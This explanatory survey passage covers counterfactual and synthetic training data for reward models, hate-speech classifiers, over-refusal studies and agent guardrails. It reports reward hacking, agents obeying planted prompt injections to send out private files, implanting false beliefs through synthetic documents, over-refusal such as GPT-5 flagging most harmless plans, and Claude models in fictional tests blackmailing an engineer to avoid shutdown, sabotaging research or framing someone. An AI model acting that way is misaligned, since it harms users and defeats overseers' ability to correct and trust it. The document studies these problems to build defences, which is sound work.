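A test that undoes an edit and checks whether the original text returns would pass regenerated text in which the edit was never made. If the generator was told to raise a dose from 5 mg to 10 mg but left it at 5 mg, changing the dose "back" to 5 mg reproduces the original. A program must therefore first confirm that the edit took effect. The test can also reject good pairs. When a surgeon's unusual decision alarms the staff, undoing the decision should make them calm again, but the model may describe their calm in different words. Comparing the texts' structures would be fairer than comparing their wording.

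### Looking for the generator's style

The remaining check is to train a classifier to tell original texts from regenerated ones. If it does no better than chance, it has found no trace of the generator. BERT identified crowd workers' revisions 77% of the time, so even human editing can fail this test.

A classifier's accuracy at telling regenerated texts from originals is hard to interpret if their structures were also edited. If all the regenerated reviews are positive, for instance, the classifier can do well by recognising positive reviews. A cleaner test is to regenerate each text from its unedited structure and compare it with the original. Only the wording should change, so any difference the classifier detects comes from the parser, the representation or the generator.

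A detectable style does most harm when it goes along with the label, as it does if a team regenerates only the positive examples.

A score near chance is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger model might find traces that a small classifier missed. This check also misses faults that leave the text looking natural. The steel with the right amount of carbon, for example, seems odd only when someone compares the text with the original.

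## Safety data for reward models and for classifiers of harm

Developers train language models to write answers that a reward model scores highly, so a spurious feature in the reward model can spread to the language models. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers or a confident tone, the language model learns to write that way whether or not its answers are right, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

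A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. In the common Bradley–Terry method, the model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted preference:

P(answer 1 is better) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer, the model can get many pairs right just by measuring length.

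### Editing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that uses a list of qualities as its intermediate representation. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its two answers and names five qualities that should matter. For one request, a table of two potential causes of global warming, it named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

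For each quality, Gemini then writes a version of the better answer with that quality made worse and a version of the worse answer with it improved. The reward model learns to score the original above its degraded version, and the improved version above its original. In the global warming example, greenhouse gases trap heat in the better answer but "make the sky brighter" in its less accurate version.

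The other kind of pair teaches the reward model to ignore spurious features such as length and style. Crome makes these pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. For example, it attaches two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, to a question about computer cables. Neither answers the question, so they should get the same score. This method avoids the risk of paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions a tie, since a paraphrase can change the content by accident. It also doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features in advance.

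The training loss combines both kinds of pair:

loss = −Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse) − λ Σ ½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

Here d is the difference in score between two tied answers, and λ, which sets the weight of the ties, is 1. A tied pair contributes 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. (The published formula has an extra minus sign that would push tied scores apart, presumably a misprint.)

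A reward model could fit the tied pairs by learning to check whether an answer is relevant and scoring all irrelevant answers equally, yet still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues nearly acknowledge this when they explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers, where bullet points would still be a spurious feature.

Crome's main filter also differs from most of those described earlier. It keeps a new pair only if an ordinary reward model, trained on the original data, predicts a label that is off by more than 0.2. This concentrates training on what the ordinary model gets wrong. But a good model will also disagree with a wrong label, so the filter probably keeps mislabelled pairs more often than correct ones. Other checks, such as automatic fluency scoring, have to remove the mislabelled pairs, but a fluent answer can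 still have the wrong label.

### How much control a list gives

A list of qualities is a weaker structure than a graph or a program. When an edit adds 4 daisies to a program, a computer can work out every consequence. A quality such as accuracy has no value to change and no recorded links to the other qualities, so what changes, and by how much, depends on the language model. The label comes from the direction of the requested change, and no program can compute it independently. Crome is therefore close to free rewriting with a named target.

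The global warming example shows how much the qualities overlap. Gemini listed an explanation of how each cause warms the planet under both completeness and clarity. It made the answer less clear by deleting the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. It made the answer less accurate by changing the explanations of greenhouse gases and land use and the statement that global warming has many causes. Gemini also listed "omission of essential details" as an improvement in conciseness, so a more concise answer could be worse overall and still get the label "better".

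The 2025 version of the study includes a theorem that the number of examples the method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. However, the theorem assumes that editing a quality leaves every spurious feature unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues justify the tied pairs partly by arguing that this assumption is false, since making an answer clearer may also change its length. In an expanded version, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) leave formal guarantees to future work and define the "causal" qualities as those that the language model identifies as relevant.

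### Where the gains came from

Srivastava and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, on about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Crome's edits increased the training set to about 3.5 times that size. The comparison method, RRM (2024), also adds data, using answers to other questions. The table shows how often each reward model chose the right answer on RewardBench, a standard test, averaged over three training runs.

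| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

These models read both answers together. When the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome's average lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.0. Crome did 3.3 points worse on Chat-Hard but still led by 10.9 points on Safety.

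The tied pairs contributed almost nothing to that safety gain. The next table gives each version's lead over RRM in points. The last column is for reWordBench, a version of RewardBench with changes, such as odd punctuation, that should not affect which answer is better.

| Pairs added | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality edits only | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +3.5 | +9.2 |
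| With ties on unrelated questions | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| With paraphrases as ties | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| With worse answers rewritten to match better ones, as ties | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +3.4 | +12.5 |

In Srivastava and colleagues' results, adding either of two kinds of tie to the quality edits slightly lowered the RewardBench average, so the results don't support their conclusion that every kind helped. The ties on unrelated questions, which Crome uses, greatly improved the Chat-Hard score but lowered the score on reWordBench, which tests more directly whether a reward model ignores spurious features.

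Gemini's own judgement could explain much of the safety gain. When Srivastava and colleagues asked Gemini to choose between the answers directly, it got 86.3% right on Safety, close to the 87.0% scored by the reward model trained on its edits. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits, the reward model scored 83.5%, below Gemma's own 86.1%. On Reasoning, the reward models beat the language models that wrote their training data by 4 to 6 points, so Crome did more there than copy those models' judgement.

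Better preference data can also provide most of the safety gain. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples from Skywork, a stronger dataset, the ordinary reward model scored 88.7% on Safety with no edits. Crome raised this to 91.4%, and RRM to 90.1%.

Some controls favour Crome. Giving RRM 50% more data left its average at 82.6%. Editing a fixed list of spurious features instead (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) gave an average 4.6 points below Crome's. That would still be about 2 points above the model with no added data, so part of the gain may not depend on choosing the right qualities.

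On RewardBench questions where the right answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, Crome chose correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the ordinary reward model. This shows that Crome can teach a preference against padding, but it is weaker evidence about spurious features that nobody named, because the training data contains padded answers marked as worse when conciseness is on Gemini's list, as it was for global warming. Language models trained with Crome's reward model wrote answers only 4% shorter than those from models trained with the ordinary one.

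On RewardBench 2, a harder test, Crome scored 63.6% overall, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the ordinary model. Crome led by more than 9 points on Safety but came last on mathematics and on following precise instructions. *Open Rubric System*, discussed below, has since surpassed these scores, reaching 90.7% in February 2026 with a far larger model.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether better scores led to safer answers by having Gemma 2 9B write several answers to each prompt and using a reward model to pick one. The prompts came from WildGuardTest, which contains harmful and harmless requests.

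| Answers to choose from | Harmful answers, ordinary reward model | Harmful answers, Crome | Harmless requests refused, ordinary reward model | Harmless requests refused, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Crome slowed reward hacking in this test but did not stop it. With 32 answers to choose from, it picked a harmful one 2.7 points less often than the ordinary reward model, with almost no increase in refusals. But it picked harmful answers more often as the number of choices grew, with a rise of 7.2 points from 2 answers to 32.

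### Successors and alternatives

Later work has changed where the list of criteria comes from and when the reward model uses it. *CDRRM* (2026) criticises lists that a language model writes in one step, because they often reflect general ideas about good answers and miss how the two answers differ. Its method compares the answers in detail before writing the criteria. The criticism applies only partly to Crome, because Gemini is given both answers when it writes Crome's list.

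*C2* (2026) trains a reward model to cope with bad lists of criteria. Each training example with criteria comes in two versions, one with a helpful list and one with a misleading one. The two versions resemble a counterfactual pair in which the answers stay fixed and the criteria change. With this training, Qwen3 8B averaged 78.5% on preference tests, matching a version that used criteria from a model four times its size.

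*Open Rubric System* (2026) applies the list directly when judging, so it needs no edited answers. It reaches 90.7% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for the best open model that only outputs a score. But a language model has to write and apply criteria for every comparison, which takes more compute than producing a single score.

Edits can also help without becoming training examples. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to change the surface of the better answer, for instance by removing its formatting, and check how much the reward model's preference moves. A large change suggests that the model is relying on formatting, so the original pair gets less weight in training:

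weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Sensitivity is the average change in the better answer's lead over the worse one, plus a penalty if the preference reverses. If the better answer leads by 1.0 with its formatting and by 0.6 without it, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

These are token edits and don't require a new label. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the method raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard questions and from 80.5% to 88.7% on safety. Qwen3 8B gained less, with increases of 4.6 points on the hard questions and 1.1 points on safety. The weights had to be updated during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the 4B model's overall score fell from 69.0% to 66.4%, presumably because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to discourage. They didn't compare the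 method with training on the edited answers as additional pairs, so their results don't show which use of the edits is better.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model instead of editing the text. Its flattery test could also be useful for checking edited data. The researchers added the same flattering opening to 80% of the better answers and 20% of the worse ones, so they knew which spurious feature the training data contained. Flattery affected their model's scores less than it affected those of other reward models.

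### Identity words in classifiers of hate

Classifiers of hateful text often flag harmless text as hateful because it names a group that hateful comments target. Counterfactual pairs can reduce this problem or make it worse, depending on what the editor does with the name.

Suppose 100 comments in the training data mention a group, 80 of them hateful, and editors write a harmless version of each hateful comment. If they always keep the group's name, 80 of the 180 comments that mention the group are hateful, or 44%. If they delete the name from half of the harmless versions, the hateful share is 80 out of 140, or 57%. If they always delete it, the share stays at 80%, and a classifier could learn from the pairs that removing the name makes a comment harmless.

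*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that people and ChatGPT both made this kind of deletion, often removing gender words to make sexist comments harmless. When editors made harmless text hateful, they often added the name of a group. Sen and colleagues warn that such pairs can increase false alarms on harmless comments about the same groups.

The study compared human edits with those of three models from the time. Two of its authors labelled 100 edits by each model for each task without seeing the originals.

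| Editor | Tokens changed, sexism | Tokens changed, hate speech | Label did not change, sexism | Label did not change, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | – | – |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14% | 42% |
| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice | 1.7–2.6 | 1.7–2.6 | about 79% | about 84% |

The smaller models often changed too little. Flan-T5, for example, changed the claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into one that they are less willing, which is still a stereotype. ChatGPT made much larger changes than people did, but many of its edits still did not change the hate speech label.

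Sen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data with each kind of edit and tested it on datasets from other sources. For hate speech, human edits gave the best results and ChatGPT's the second best. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. They deliberately left the labels of the machine edits unchecked, so the comparison tested a fully automatic pipeline. Removing mislabeled examples would probably have narrowed the gap between human and machine edits.

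ChatGPT's safety training caused some of the bad labels. ChatGPT sometimes declined to write a hateful version of a comment, and the program that screened out refusals missed some of them, so polite refusals entered the training data labeled "hateful". Any pipeline that asks a model for harmful text needs to check for mislabeled refusals.

These results are from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model. A newer model's edits should more often produce the intended label, but it could still delete the name of a group when making a hateful comment harmless, because the edited comment would have the correct label. A separate check could compare how often the name appears in hateful and harmless texts after editing.

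Another approach is to change the name of the group and keep the label, which trains the model to ignore identity. This is wrong for questions where identity matters, such as which treatment suits a patient of a given age. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) addresses this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details. Each pair is labelled by whether those details affect what a correct answer requires. If they don't, the method equalises the average reward for the two prompts during reinforcement learning. Labelling relevance matters because a model can give such details too little weight or too much, as GPT-4o did with age and race in Toker and colleagues' nurse interviews.

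### Matched harmful and harmless requests

Safety training can cause a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call *over-refusal*. A structured description of a request could separate what the user wants to do, to whom or what, and in what situation. Changing only what the user wants to do would then give a pair of requests on the same topic with opposite labels, "answer" and "refuse".

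*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses a simple version of this design to study existing models. One set of requests concerns personal finance and has five levels, from planning a household budget to hiding the proceeds of a crime. The sentences stay as similar as possible while the intent becomes more harmful. The study also includes pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but their wording shows which is which. In one pair, the harmful request mentions not getting caught, and the harmless one includes the word "honestly". A model trained on such pairs could learn to detect this wording instead of the intent.

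*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) comes closer to a full pipeline. Each of its 600 pairs starts from a record of the requested action, a sentence template and some fixed details. GPT-4o-mini uses the record to write two requests, one that a model should refuse because the target doesn't exist or can't be verified, and one that it should refuse because answering would be unsafe. A second step revises requests that contain obvious clues, such as "fictional" or "illegally", or that differ too much in form. Since a model should refuse both requests in each pair, this data could not teach it when to help. But the same procedure could produce pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and the second step would address the problem with words like "honestly".

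Grammatical form also needs to stay the same within each pair. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that a model refused 25% of harmless requests phrased as commands and 30% of those phrased as statements, the highest rates of any grammatical form. The model also refused harmful requests most often in these two forms. Training on a dataset that contains mostly harmful commands and harmless questions could strengthen the link between grammatical form and refusal. A structured description can specify grammatical form separately from intent, so that a program can write requests with every combination of the two.

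The two studies of matched requests tested existing models and did not train on the pairs, so they don't show whether such data would reduce over-refusal. Crome's training data included edited answers, but this data left the refusal rate for harmless requests almost unchanged.

The wording of the refusals in the training data may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each refusal into a stock phrase that declines the request and an explanation of why. To find which explanations help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, it varies whether each part is present, where the stock phrase appears, and whether the explanation mentions the specific request. These two parts form another simple intermediate representation, but of the model's answer instead of the user's request.

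Models trained on such data also need harder tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test collections and found that the older over-refusal tests were close to saturated. A model that already answers nearly every harmless request on those tests has little room to improve its score, even if it still refuses unusual harmless requests elsewhere.

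## Safety data from edited agent plans and scenario descriptions

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, and it often writes a plan before it acts. The plan is a list of steps, so a program can edit it without parsing anything. If the last step is to email a sales report to the manager, changing the recipient to a stranger makes a harmless plan risky, so its label changes too. Developers use edited plans to train *guardrails*, which are models that check an agent's current or planned actions and flag unsafe ones. Real examples of unsafe behaviour are scarce because real runs can be "expensive, sensitive, or unsafe to collect at scale" (*ATBench*, 2026).

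### Adding a risk to a harmless plan

*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuraGen, which generates plans, and Safiron, a guardrail trained on them. AuraGen starts from a description of a setting, including its tools and constraints. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, writes a user's request and a harmless plan to fulfil it. AuraGen then picks one of eight kinds of risk, such as a privacy violation or a financial loss, and one of four ways to insert it into the plan. The examples in this table are invented. The original plan is to query the sales database, write a report and email it to the manager.

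| Method | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | One step becomes harmful | The agent emails the report to a stranger |
| Several steps | A run of steps becomes harmful | The agent invents sales figures and writes them into the report |
| New branch | The plan breaks off and ends differently | After the query, the agent deletes the customer records |
| Bridged branch | Harmful steps replace the middle, but the last step stays | The agent copies customer addresses to a public folder, then emails the manager |

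Pearl's method would recompute everything downstream of the changed step. AuraGen edits one step, leaves the later ones alone, and relies on a filter to discard plans in which they no longer make sense. For example, an agent can't sensibly update account balances from payment records it has just deleted, but it can copy a report to an outside address and carry on as before. The filter is therefore more likely to keep plans in which the harmful step doesn't disturb the rest.

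The filter is a small language model that rates each edited plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Two concern the order and effects of the steps. The others are whether the risk label fits, whether the explanation is adequate, and whether an attacker would gain more than the attack costs. The last criterion suits theft but fits poorly when an agent deletes files by mistake.

Simple cut-offs on these ratings helped little. When Huang and colleagues kept only plans that scored above 2 on every criterion, the guardrail trained on them identified the kind of risk correctly 54.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% with no filter. Filtering with a classifier trained on human decisions to keep or discard plans raised this to 60.2%. The guardrail's accuracy at telling harmless plans from risky ones changed little, from 93.9% with no filter to 95.1% with the classifier.

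### What Safiron learned

Huang and colleagues tested Safiron, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. It classified 94.9% of all plans correctly and caught 97.3% of the risky ones. GPT-5 caught 99.0% of the risky plans but classified only 42.5% of all plans correctly, which implies it flagged about 95% of the harmless ones. Labeling every plan harmless would have scored 59.9%, and the best general-purpose model scored 65.2%. Since reviewers had approved the harmless plans, GPT-5 was probably overcautious with this prompt, and a newer model or another prompt might do much better.

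The test also favours Safiron because its risks came from the same list and the same four methods as those in the training data, although eight language models wrote the plans and three reviewers had to approve each pair. In many pairs, one model wrote the harmless plan and another inserted the risk. Huang and colleagues did this to avoid relying on a single model's style, but only the risky plans mix two styles, so style could again help predict the label. As a control, the second model could insert a harmless step into some of the harmless plans.

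The best filter learned from decisions that reviewers made while building the test set, which was supposed to be kept out of training. The gain from that filter may partly reflect those reviewers' preferences.

Two experts also edited harmless plans by hand for a smaller test. It had 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each of two systems in which several agents work together. With an extra model that converts plans into a standard format, Safiron classified over 90% of the plans correctly. This is better evidence that it can recognise risks from another source, although AuraGen had generated the harmless plans.

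Safiron did much worse on data from other sources. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own guardrail on three tests of whole runs and two of single actions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Whole runs | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron (8B) | 56.4% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, no guardrail training | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| StepGuard (4B) | 83.0% | 84.8% |
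| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |

Safiron scored below a model half its size with no guardrail training. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Safiron learned from plans, while these tests include the results of each action. But a guardrail that had learned what makes an action dangerous should have kept more of its accuracy.

Other guardrails share Safiron's problem. *BraveGuard* (2026) tested guardrails on runs that an agent called OpenClaw had carried out on a computer. With GPT-5.5 running the agent, existing guardrails averaged 38.8% accuracy, while guardrails trained on OpenClaw runs averaged 82.4%. The guardrails trained on OpenClaw runs did less well on ATBench, which records runs in a different format, and *BraveGuard* attributes most of the gap to the format. No published test appears to have used logs from people's ordinary use of agents, which would be the most useful check.

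### Runs that share a beginning

Later systems edit whole runs, including the results of each action, so that a guardrail can learn when a risk arises and how an agent should respond to it. *AgentDoG* (2026) starts with a structured plan that fixes the kind of risk, the point where it appears and whether the agent will handle it safely. A language model then writes the run to match. For example, an agent might read a web page that contains a planted instruction to send out private files. The run is safe if the agent recognises the instruction as an attack and unsafe if it obeys. Since the attack appears in both kinds of run, a guardrail that flags every run containing one will mislabel the safe runs.

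Zheng and colleagues use more closely matched safe and unsafe runs. Their program generates an unsafe run, keeps everything before the first unsafe action, and has a model rewrite the rest in two ways. In one version the agent declines the risky action, and in the other it finishes the task safely by different means. A separate harmless run uses the same tools, so the guardrail can't classify a run as unsafe just because it uses a particular tool.

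Adding those harmless runs raised the F1 score on one test of single actions from 69.2 to 75.2. Labelling the individual steps raised average accuracy on whole runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. Zheng and colleagues kept the amount of data the same in these comparisons. But they didn't compare paired runs, which share a beginning, against unrelated safe and unsafe runs, so their results don't show how much the pairing contributed.

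The training carried over to new sources of risk. A version trained on only two sources scored 74.9% on the other six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the same model without this training. All eight sources come from ATBench's list, so this shows transfer between risks more than between kinds of data.

StepGuard also cut the success rate of attacks on running agents by 77.3% on average across two sets of tasks, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which contains openly harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

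*AgentDoG2* (2026) starts from real, harmless workflows. A program chooses a point in the workflow and adds a risk, such as a suspicious tool result. A model then writes one unsafe continuation and three safe ones. In one safe version the agent refuses or asks for help, in another it deals with the risk and finishes the task, and in the third it ignores the risk and carries on. If a continuation fails a check, the program has it repaired, because long runs contain so many errors that discarding the failures would waste most of the data.

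The next table compares the accuracy of AgentDoG2 with that of its predecessor at five sizes. R-Judge is an older test from other researchers. ATBench-Pro comes from the same generation process as AgentDoG2's training data but uses different source material.

| Size | R-Judge | ATBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 81.2 → 76.6 | 65.6 → 75.4 |
| 2B | 78.4 → 80.1 | 53.0 → 78.3 |
| 4B | 90.4 → 83.3 | 72.1 → 80.3 |
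| 8B | 86.9 → 78.4 | 66.9 → 81.0 |
| 9B | 81.4 → 88.8 | 72.9 → 78.4 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 12.6 points on ATBench-Pro and fell by 2.2 points on R-Judge. *Break, Perturb, Build* had a similar result, with large gains on its own questions and almost none on expert-written ones. The difference between ATBench-Pro and R-Judge may have other causes. R-Judge runs are far shorter, with about 5 messages compared with 95, and AgentDoG2 answers without first writing out its reasoning, which may lower its accuracy.

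### Running the edited plan

In most of these systems, a language model simulates each tool's output. Running the edited plan shows its consequences more reliably. *StateGuard* (2026), which concerns data analysis rather than safety, replays a recorded run up to a chosen step, replaces one action, and lets the agent continue. It discards the new run if anything before that step differs from the recording. This comes close to Pearl's three steps, with replay in place of abduction.

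*MobileGrail* (2026) has agents operate simulated phone apps and labels a run unsafe only if some action actually had an effect beyond what the user had authorised. An agent that meant to send a private photo but pressed the wrong button would not produce an unsafe example.

The matching harmless run in *MobileGrail* performs the same operation, but either the user asked for it or the content is permissible. This complements the pairs from Zheng and colleagues, which keep the situation the same and change the action. A guardrail trained only on changed actions could learn that sending a file is always dangerous. In *MobileGrail*, sending the file is right in one run and wrong in the other, so the guardrail has to check what the user authorised.

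Language models can also generate pairs freely, without an intermediate plan. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) gives 74 open language models the definition of a risk and prompts each to write a risky example and a harmless one with similar wording. Using so many models makes it harder for a guardrail to rely on any one model's style. As with free rewriting, though, there is no record of what was supposed to stay the same.

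Adding risky steps to plans doesn't cover failures in which an agent omits a necessary step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that most guardrails check for forbidden actions and miss duties left undone. For example, an agent could give a contractor temporary access to a database and never revoke it. Every action the agent took would be permitted, but failing to revoke access would cause harm. Deleting the revocation step from a plan could easily produce such an example. The new label would be correct only if nothing else in the plan, such as an automatic expiry date, ended the access.

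### Labels for steps of reasoning

A chain of reasoning is also a list of steps, and a *process reward model* checks each one. Training it requires a label for every step, and labels from people are expensive. One alternative is to insert mistakes into correct solutions, much as AuraGen inserts risks into plans, but the mistakes tend to look artificial. Another is to have a model continue the solution from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer, but this takes a lot of compute, and a model can reach the right answer even after a bad step.

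In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used software to find mistakes that language models made on their own. In their system, FoVer, the models write solutions in formal notation, and then Z3, a logic solver, and Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, label the steps.

Suppose the premises are A → B, B → C and A, and the task is to prove C. A model might write:

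1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

The conclusion is true, but the second step cites the wrong premise. To test a step, the solver looks for a case in which everything the step cites is true and its conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, but for step 2 it finds one where A and B are true and C is false, so it labels step 2 wrong. Checking only the final answer would have missed this error.

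Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps in this way, half of them wrong, and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as checkers. They kept the training steps in formal notation, so no translation into English could make a label wrong. The checkers then had to generalise from formal notation to ordinary language.

To a useful extent, they did. On ProcessBench, which contains maths solutions in ordinary language, the measure of success was how often a checker scored a correct step above a wrong one. This rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. Using the checkers to choose the best of seven solutions brought smaller gains:

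| Checker | Logic tests | Maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 → 50.6 | 53.0 → 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.2 → 56.6 | 64.8 → 66.2 |

The gains were statistically significant in maths but not in logic. One reason for the smaller gains is that a better checker can't help when all seven solutions are wrong. The checkers also improved on tests quite unlike the training tasks, including natural language inference. These are small models from 2024, and the comparison is with the same models before training, so it doesn't show whether models learn more from natural mistakes than from inserted ones.

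FoVer doesn't edit its steps, so its data contains no counterfactual pairs, but they would be easy to add. For example, replacing a single premise in step 2, "A → B", with "B → C" makes the step valid, and the solver can confirm the new label.

This method depends on having software that can determine whether a step is right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that other automatic labels for reasoning steps can be less accurate than labels from people or strong language models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that models can still exploit flaws in a learned checker, and that the correctness of an agent's action is often unclear until later. Z3 can prove that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't determine whether a user would have wanted an email sent unless someone first writes down exactly what the user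 allowed.

### Descriptions of a false world

The edited structure can also describe a whole situation. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a researcher writes an account of a world in which some false statement is true. A language model expands the account into many documents that present the statement as fact, and the researcher trains another model on them. Researchers usually do this to change what the trained model believes, for instance to study how a particular belief affects its behavior.

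Changing one fact in the account gives two sets of documents, but the documents don't form matched pairs because the language model invents different people, events and details for each one. A stricter design would use the same outlines for both sets and change only the fact, much as Toker and colleagues reused their personas and templates.

Measuring the effect of training a model on a false fact requires a proper control. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses the example of a new planet discovered in 2025. Training on documents about this planet also exposes the model to a lot of machine-written text about astronomy, so comparing it with the model before this training would mix the effect of the fact with the effect of the other text. The better control is a model trained on similar documents that don't include the discovery of a planet.

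The planet example also shows that side effects are hard to define, because someone has to decide which other beliefs should change, as with the surgeon and the broken femur. The study examines whether training on the discovery makes a model assign a higher probability to astronomy textbooks changing in 2026. That would be a sensible consequence, since textbooks should include a new planet. A change in the model's belief about the boiling point of water would be unintended.

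Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such implanted beliefs. They checked whether a model uses the belief in related problems, such as rough estimates several steps removed from it, whether it keeps the belief when challenged or asked to examine it, and whether its internal activity represents the belief in the same way as real knowledge. Beliefs implanted by training on documents often passed these tests, while those implanted by simple prompts or direct edits to the model's internals did not. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile, and the model represented them differently from true ones, so it hadn't fully absorbed the edits in those documents.

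Wider effects can be hard to predict from direct questions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. Their answers shifted less as the questions moved further from politics, yet the training still affected a separate task that measures gender bias. The training data were conversations rather than documents about a false fact, but the result is a reason to test more than the neighbouring beliefs.

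Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closest to a controlled comparison of whole descriptions. They trained models on documents about a model specification, which sets out how a model should behave, and then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the specification, so the difference must come from the documents. But the comparison is between whole sets of documents, so it doesn't show which sentence in a specification caused the difference.

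### Training on cases like the test

Generating scenarios from a description makes it easy to produce thousands of cases that resemble a known failure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in fictional tests. Each test gives the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmailing an engineer over an affair to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime.

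Claude wrote thousands of similar scenarios, and the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which it did not take the unethical option. The rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. These responses explained the choice better, and after training on them the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

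The model made the right choice in both sets of responses, so a check of label validity would have rated them equally. The difference lay in the reasons. This matters for edited plans too, because a dataset that records only "safe" or "unsafe" leaves the reasons out. (Safiron and StepGuard both learn from explanations as well as labels, though neither study measured what the explanations added.)

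Training on these scenarios improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the training makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

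Data that looked less like the tests worked better. In one dataset, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so it has no tools and makes no decision of its own. About 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Answer quality again mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

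In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the original models had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems do in science fiction. A small counterfactual edit supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name should make no difference to what is right.

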